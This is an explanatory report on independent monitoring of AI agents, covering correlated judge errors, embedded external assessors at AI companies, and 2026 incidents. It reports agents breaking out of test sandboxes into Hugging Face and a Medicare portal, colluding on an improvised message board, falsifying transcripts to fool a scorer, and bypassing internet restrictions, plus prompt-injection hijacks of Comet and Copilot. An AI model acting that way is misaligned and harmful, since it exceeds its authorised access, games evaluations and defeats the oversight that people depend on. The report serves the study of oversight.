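Hossain and colleagues did not establish why the frontier models share so many errors, and they warn against applying their numbers to other models or tasks. An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. In one experiment, the researchers changed the reference answers to create such a group. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent, but their majority verdicts became less reliable.

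None of these studies measured what a monitor misses when it watches an agent at work. A bank could measure this for its own pair of monitors by planting actions for them to catch, as it would for a single monitor. If each monitor misses 10% of 200 planted actions, both would miss about two of the same actions if their misses were uncorrelated, and about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. Even a test this small would usually distinguish the two cases.

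### Can one language model monitor another?

Yeomans argues in his RTInsights article that two models trained on largely the same internet will make the same mistakes. Ten such models could vote unanimously for a wrong answer, raising everyone's confidence without improving accuracy.

The studies support Yeomans's worry about unanimity. Kohli counted 51 questions out of 1,000 that all nine models got wrong. But Yeomans's conclusion doesn't follow, because a correlation of 0.56 is well below 1. In the frontier example above, the second model still catches four errors in ten. OpenAI's monitors, which rely partly on the company's own language models, also caught the September breach described earlier. A language model can therefore be a useful monitor of another language model, but it would be a mistake to multiply their miss rates as if their errors were independent.

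A monitor can also be too lenient when it grades work by a model similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen when a judge would have given the same wrong answer and so marks it as correct.

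Yeomans wants a supervisor with a different architecture, but the evidence that this would be enough is weak. Goel and colleagues included models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual language-model design, and concluded from a preliminary analysis that switching to it may not add much diversity. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on about 5,000 judgements of essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

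Decider is a fine-tuned language model, so its result is weak evidence about monitors with a truly different architecture. Part of the overlap may also come from the human labels, since the models tended to mark more harshly than people did, and a shared marking convention would show up as shared error. Still, a monitor can have a different name, maker and output format and make mistakes on largely the same cases as the others.

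The evidence a monitor sees may matter more than how it works inside. The judges in all of these experiments read the same material, so the results don't show how much separate evidence would help, and the case for it rests on reasoning. Yeomans's own example supports it. In the first court case to end in a sanction for invented citations, the lawyer had grown suspicious and asked ChatGPT whether the cited cases were real, and it answered that they were. A second chatbot that didn't look the cases up might have given the same answer. A search of a case-law database would probably have shown that they were invented, even if another language model had run the search and read the results.

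The bank faces the same choice. Suppose two men share a name and the search results mention only the richer one. A second model from a different provider that reads those results has no evidence that anything is wrong. A copy of the agent's own model might notice the mistake if it also receives the client's date of birth and the company register. If, to use invented numbers, both checks miss 10% of such mistakes, the second provider's model at a correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5% uncaught, and the better-informed copy at 0.1 leaves 1.9%. If the register is wrong, every monitor that consults it will be wrong too.

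### The argument for structural separation

So far the case for independence has been about how many errors get through. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026), a philosophy of science preprint on PhilSci-Archive, argues that an AI company can't govern its own system even if its internal monitor is perfect.

Sawaf argues that governing, like refereeing or auditing, by definition requires a judge whose authority doesn't come from the party it judges. A football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing at all. Sawaf also argues that an evaluator that shares a "substrate" with the system it evaluates is unreliable, because it will drift when the system drifts, and an attacker who compromises one compromises both. Self-evaluation works only if the evaluator is trivially independent, like a thermostat measuring a room, or if its failures are unrelated to the system's.

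Finally, Sawaf separates capability from legitimacy. An internal monitor might catch every harmful output, but outsiders would have only the company's word for it. This is why courts, financial auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators all had to become independent of those they judged. Sawaf thinks current AI governance lacks this independence, because even outside regulators depend on companies to report and cooperate. Sawaf proposes a separate layer that sits between the AI system and its users, answers to somebody other than the operator, and can stop an output before it takes effect. Others must be able to inspect the layer's decisions.

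Legitimacy is the strongest argument for independence. A customer, court or regulator has good reason to discount a company's report that its own monitor found nothing, and making the monitor more accurate wouldn't change that.

The point about reliability is weaker, because "substrate" covers too many different arrangements. A model that grades its own answers shares nearly everything with the system. A different model, run on other servers by a separate team in the same company, shares far less, and the correlation between its errors and the system's is a matter of degree. Moving the monitor outside the company doesn't lower that correlation if the outside firm runs the same model on the same evidence, as in the earlier HELIOS example. The point about words doesn't support the one about reliability, since a team that officiates its own match may still notice some of its fouls.

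One objection to separating the monitor from the company is that it would see less. Only people inside the company can examine the model's internal activity or its full written reasoning, and those may reveal a problem that doesn't show in the final output. Sawaf agrees that serious oversight needs this depth of access but argues that the monitor doesn't have to be inside the company to have it. Auditors and drug regulators get deep access and remain independent, and AI monitors could too if somebody designed a similar arrangement.

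The precedents show that such an arrangement is possible, but the preprint doesn't provide one. As described, the proposed layer has access to what users send and what the system produces or does, but not to the reasoning in between. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper and offers no empirical evaluation.

A bank choosing a second monitor can use the formula to work out how much lost visibility it could tolerate. Suppose its first monitor, A, misses 10% of harmful actions. An internal monitor that reads the agent's reasoning also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with A's. An outside monitor sees only inputs, outputs and actions, but its misses have a correlation of 0.1 with A's.

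| Second monitor | Its own miss rate | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 10% | 5.5% |
| Outside | 30% | 4.4% |
| Outside | 40% | 5.5% |
| Outside | 50% | 6.5% |

On these invented figures, the outside monitor could miss four times as many harmful actions as the internal one and still be equally useful as a second check. If it missed more than that, its independence would not make up for its reduced visibility. An outside monitor that could also read the agent's reasoning might avoid this trade-off, but the company would have to grant that access or be required to by law.

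## Outside assessors inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in embedded assessors, giving outsiders access to some of what only the companies' own staff had been able to see. The assessors stay for weeks or months, examine the company's models and safeguards, and report what they find. Each company kept control of its own monitoring.

An assessor at the bank in the earlier examples could plant logins that use a manager's password and count how many the monitor flagged, though unlike the monitor it would probably not be watching when the agent made a real one. It could also find out who can switch the monitor off, and ask reviewers how carefully they read their queue. The bank's own staff could do all of this too, but they might be reluctant to report a bad result, and outsiders might not believe them if they reported a good one.

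### Testing a monitor from inside

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

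Someone who read only the monitor's alerts would have struggled to find that weakness, because an action that escapes monitoring raises no alert. That is a good reason to let outsiders see how the system is built. But an assessment goes out of date quickly. METR and Redwood examined the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, and the public summary came out on 22 October. OpenAI received the full 61-page report and could redact sensitive information from the public version. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

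Evaluations just before a release are often shorter still. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator can question a model in four days but can hardly study how the company monitors it.

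OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that evaluators are losing the ability to see how models behave when they believe nobody is watching, because the models recognise tests. Records of what a model did in ordinary internal use avoid part of this problem, but outsiders can read them only if the company gives them access.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's,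 allowing them to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

This access is broad on paper, but Accenture's independence is weaker. Accenture and Anthropic have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR describes the relationship as promoting business use of Anthropic's tools. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude's safeguards, publishing it could cost another part of Accenture some sales.

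The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will also fund Accenture's work directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had a similar weakness when it took part of its funds from the Shuttle programme it was checking. A customer can't rule out that Faculty's staff would soften a finding, though none of this shows that they would. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

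Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its approach to safety. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic is also discussing a role for METR, which would fund its own work. A second assessor without Accenture's commercial ties would be a useful check if it examined some of the same questions.

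### The conditions evaluators asked for

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an industry group for organisations that evaluate AI. Its letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. The companies they assess don't own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
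2. Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
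4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding they can count on even if their conclusions are unflattering.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the first condition. The direct payment does not, because the letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings. But the fourth condition requires more than a fixed fee. If Anthropic could decline to renew the contract after a critical report, Accenture would have a reason to soften its criticism even if no single payment depended on its findings.

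Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted these terms. The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, included the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. Both organisations were soon negotiating with OpenAI.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to Amodei's pledge by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, the companies pledged in the accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

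On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce study and test AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge and suspects the company is retreating from it. The agreements could satisfy the Accord without meeting Altman's pledge, going by the wording NPR quotes.

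| Assessor | Task | Access | Payment and other ties | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays; the two have a joint business group | Can report incidents and inform the public; no reporting standard yet |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed models, data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI approves | Has done research with OpenAI before | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
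| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Models in training, which it studies with its own platform | Reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI | Will publish some findings; writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, plus training, test and monitoring records from that run | Says it takes no payment from AI companies; gets some free computing | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
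| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | The internal resources its task requires | Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Apollo's assessment is the largest step beyond the summer's pilot. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about two years of labour if all of them work full-time, compared with roughly six weeks for the two researchers from METR and Redwood.

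Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim matters most for monitoring, because the third depends on it. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable signs, monitors might find no attempts during internal use even if some had occurred.

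METR has the most freedom within its task. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR will decide what to look for in it and which experiments to try, including searches for failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a separate assessment of the monitors. Its scope was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model. That could reveal more about the company than another round of tests would, because tests have little value if managers ignore the results.

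### What Apollo can see and publish

With four assessors, OpenAI comes close to meeting the Forum's second condition, but it does less well on access. Apollo can examine relevant code, training data, and the results of training runs, along with the model's reasoning and rewards where available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But this access covers only the claims, models and periods that the two sides have agreed on. Apollo's report could be accurate about everything it examined and still miss a monitor that failed for two weeks outside an agreed period.

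OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable. Apollo would find this promise hard to enforce, since it can't always judge whether a document it has never seen is a security risk.

The rules on publication give Apollo more protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This goes further than the summer's pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

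A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentioned that one of the monitors had been switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo could not establish it independently, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions, but could not tell readers that the monitor had been off.

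### "Employee-like access"

Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

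Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. At the bank, a reviewer might mention that everyone closes a certain kind of alarm unread on Friday afternoons, which no assessor would think to ask about. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an employee with something awkward to report may well keep quiet.

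OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

The reply is partly fair. Anthropic has also said that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. CNA reports that companies also fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, which is a legitimate worry because an assessor may well work for several developers. But the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before OpenAI signed the agreements, so the company had a detailed proposal to work from. The lack of an industry standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised.

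The dispute intensified when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They later said they feared the company was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face breach. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

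Korbak knows from experience what outside investigators need, though he may also resent a company that has just dismissed him. Boise State Public Radio's article gives no reason for the dismissals. In its statement in the article, OpenAI defends the assessment programme but doesn't address the dismissals. The sequence of events is therefore not evidence that OpenAI dismissed the three for supporting outside evaluation, but it may still discourage the remaining staff from speaking openly to an assessor.

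Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Forum's letter, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The November agreements fit his description of the companies' power, because staff of METR and Transluce had signed a letter asking for the same access as a senior employee, and two months later their organisations accepted a company's offer of some of the resources its researchers use.

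### Money, friendships and products

It is hard for an assessor to be fully independent, even if it takes no fee. METR, for example, says it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees and decides its own research methods. But it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

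Some ties between assessors and AI companies are unavoidable in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. A company can more easily find an assessor that doesn't depend on it for money than one whose staff know nobody there. METR publishes its ties, so readers can at least take them into account.

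Goodfire's role is different because it is there mainly to help OpenAI improve its models. OpenAI describes the objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", for which Goodfire will use its own platform. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but if its tools became part of OpenAI's monitoring, Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge whether that monitoring worked.

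An assessor that depends on the company's fees may go easy on the monitor, but one that also sells monitoring products has a conflict of interest in the other direction, because it gains when it finds the existing monitor inadequate. The Forum's letter rules out significant commercial business with the company under assessment, but an assessor could still sell monitoring tools to that company's customers, such as banks. A bank that hires an assessor should ask what else the assessor sells and to whom.

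### How much assurance an assessment gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). Apollo's assessment belongs towards the lower end because it lasts four months, covers agreed models and periods, and relies on evidence that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI may be cooperating honestly, but Apollo's terms don't let it verify that independently. An auditor at the top level would watch continuously and would be hard to distinguish from an independent monitor.

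A bank that rents a model from OpenAI will learn little about its own risks from the coming reports. The first assessments cover training and OpenAI's internal use, so they won't test whether the bank's monitor would detect an onboarding agent using a manager's password. The bank would need its own assessor for that, and it could offer better terms than OpenAI has. It could let the assessor choose which weeks and cases to examine, speak privately with any reviewer, and send the findings straight to the bank's board. If the bank agreed the fee for several assessments in advance, the assessor would not lose the next assessment over a critical report.

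## The incidents of 2026 and who noticed them

In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems or exposed private data. These incidents are the best available evidence of how monitoring performs outside a planned test, because accounts of them often record who noticed, how long it took and what the company did next. All five cases below involved agents that the companies were testing, training or using internally, not customers' agents.

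| Incident | Setting | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March | Internal use | Unclear | Two hours until someone caught it |
| Anthropic, from April | Evaluations | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed the breaches | Up to four months until disclosure |
| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI evaluation | OpenAI, while searching old records | 54 days until discovery, 84 until OpenAI told Australia |
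| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI evaluation | Hugging Face | About two days; OpenAI took nine to trace the breach to its own agents |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training run | OpenAI's monitors | Apparently within 15 minutes |

### The Hugging Face breach

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. In July OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it didn't intend to release. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). They were looking for ways to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying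 to break things".

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intrusion. It had cut off the agents by 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI staff found passwords and keys that Hugging Face had already replaced, and on 20 July they connected the two cases.

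OpenAI had received warnings long before that. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a software repository. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the repository. OpenAI took the repository offline, tightened access and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again.

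The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, so the failure was in not intervening. A second monitor that could only send alerts would have sent another alert to people who had already decided to continue the test. A monitor with authority to pause the test until somebody explained the message board might have prevented the breach.

Whether that monitor had to be independent depends on why OpenAI carried on. OpenAI's report attributes the decision partly to the leaders responsible for incident response not knowing how significant the agents' messages were. If so, an outsider with the same information might have made the same choice, and better communication between OpenAI's teams would have helped more. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, instead blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face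 hack*. If that is right, the case for organisational independence is much stronger.

OpenAI also had a more suitable monitor that it wasn't using here. It had monitored models' reasoning mainly in internal coding, not in research runs like this one. OpenAI's replay, described earlier, suggests that its newer monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI would not have needed an outside organisation to extend them to the test.

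The case for technical independence is clearer. In the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with the monitor. OpenAI now wants overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, so that defeating one doesn't defeat the others.

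Hugging Face's detection was independent of OpenAI in both senses. It relied on Hugging Face's records, and nobody there gained from letting the test continue. But Hugging Face could only see the agents once they had arrived, and it couldn't shut them down at the source.

Hugging Face also discovered an unexpected dependence on AI providers. When it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A bank whose monitor runs on a rented model could be blocked in the same way during an attack.

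### METR's review of the breach

OpenAI then let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher working for METR spent six days at the company, instead of the planned two. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation was separate from the METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring described earlier, and its agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

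Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The ExploitGym scorer, an automated program, decided whether each agent had passed. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

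Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined in anyway. A monitor that read even one agent's reasoning could therefore have found something to flag. This is evidence against Arora's statement to The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger appeared only in the group as a whole. Watching the whole group would still have helped staff understand how large the attack was.

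Arora's other claim, that one in five agents had tried to tamper with their records, also seems too strong. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% had expressed interest in tampering. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small and obvious tests. In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. These could both be true if the monitors use records other than those transcripts. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

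The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They could not read them all in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages. One agent missed a large amount of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers, wrote that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

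Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second Sol agent to recheck, it suggested that the first Sol agent might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The reviewers noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

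This is a practical example of a checker sharing the blind spots of what it checks. In the judging experiments described earlier, small open-weight models shared few errors with frontier models. Running a small model on a sample of the transcripts might have exposed some of Sol's mistakes, though the small model would have made more of its own. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but the review could not have been done without AI in the time available.

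The records had gaps too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The reviewers estimated that they ended up with just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

METR has called for broader investigations after incidents like this. According to The Decoder, these would also examine which safeguards were active, how training contributed to the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

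### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent in an internal evaluation was researching public spending on medicine. After a government health agency's site refused it access to non-public data, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

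Nobody noticed the intrusion when it happened. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while searching past runs for misconduct, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI told Australia 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent.

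A monitor watching the agent could have shortened the first delay, the 54 days between the intrusion and its discovery. Arora told The Indian Express that the agent showed his warning sign, a second attempt after a refusal. Almost any monitor, including OpenAI's own, could run a rule to detect this. But to prevent the intrusion, the monitor would have had to block the second attempt or pause the agent within minutes.

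Organisational independence mattered more in the 30 days after the discovery. A company that has to report its own agent's intrusion has a reason to keep checking the facts before it does. An outside monitor with a duty to warn victims would have had less reason to wait and could have told Australia in August that the investigation was continuing. OpenAI may have delayed only out of caution, but Australia had no other source of information and couldn't investigate or fix the weakness in the meantime.

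An independent monitor has to receive the relevant evidence and recognise it. Services Australia was as independent of OpenAI as Hugging Face was, yet it missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect it. They possibly missed it because it was smaller. The attack on Hugging Face generated thousands of events over a weekend, whereas the Medicare agent read some files and left one small file behind.

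### Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's September case

Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March an internal Meta agent exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before someone caught it. They don't say who caught it or how, so the case is weak evidence about independent monitoring. Two hours is short compared with the 84 days in the Medicare case, but long enough for someone to copy the data. A blocking monitor might have prevented the exposure if it had recognised the data as sensitive.

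Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Meta also reported after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems in testing, according to Axios.

If a monitor relies on the evaluation's own settings to decide which systems are off limits, any mistake in those settings will carry over to the monitor. Logs of the traffic leaving the test environment could still reveal a connection to a real organisation. Anthropic's own security team could check these logs, so the case supports technical independence more than organisational independence.

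On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident appears to be the September breach described earlier, which OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes. An outside monitor could hardly have been much faster. It could have confirmed OpenAI's account, which is valuable to outsiders but would not have changed the outcome.

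### From test runs to customers' agents

The conditions in the Hugging Face case were much more dangerous than those in an ordinary product. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it let some agents reason for far longer than customers can. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

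After the breach, OpenAI put its models through the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. With this setup, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also tried auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI recommends the feature to customers, so a bank should check that its own agents have it switched on.

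With enough agents, some will still break in even after safeguards make break-ins 100 times rarer. To use invented numbers, if one test run in 1,000 ends in a break-in and safeguards reduce that to one in 100,000, a million customer tasks a day would still produce ten break-ins.

Some of the tasks on which agents misbehaved were also quite ordinary. In May an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the documents linked in it, so it tried to break into the software repository to get them. The Medicare agent was looking for public statistics. A bank's onboarding agent could face a similar obstacle when a court-records service refuses its request. These cases are good evidence that a blocked agent may look for a forbidden route, but the bank can't use them to estimate how often its own agent will.

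The human failures could occur as easily in a bank as in an AI company. A bank's staff could dismiss an alert or leave a warning unread in a shared mailbox, even if its AI agents behaved much better than OpenAI's test models.

Outsiders may also try to take control of the agents in customer products, a danger that these incidents barely involve. Srikumar and Nguyen describe two cases from 2025. In one, instructions hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to obtain login details. In the other, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker use an email to make it hand over sensitive files. A monitor tuned only to catch agents that go too far in trying to finish their work could miss an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

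### The incidents nobody publishes

An incident usually becomes public because a victim notices it or a company discloses it. When a monitor stops an agent in time, there is often no victim and little reason to publish anything. OpenAI's monitor of internal coding escalated roughly 1,000 cases in five months, and the public knows almost nothing about any of them except the 20 September case. Published incidents therefore overrepresent the failures of monitors.

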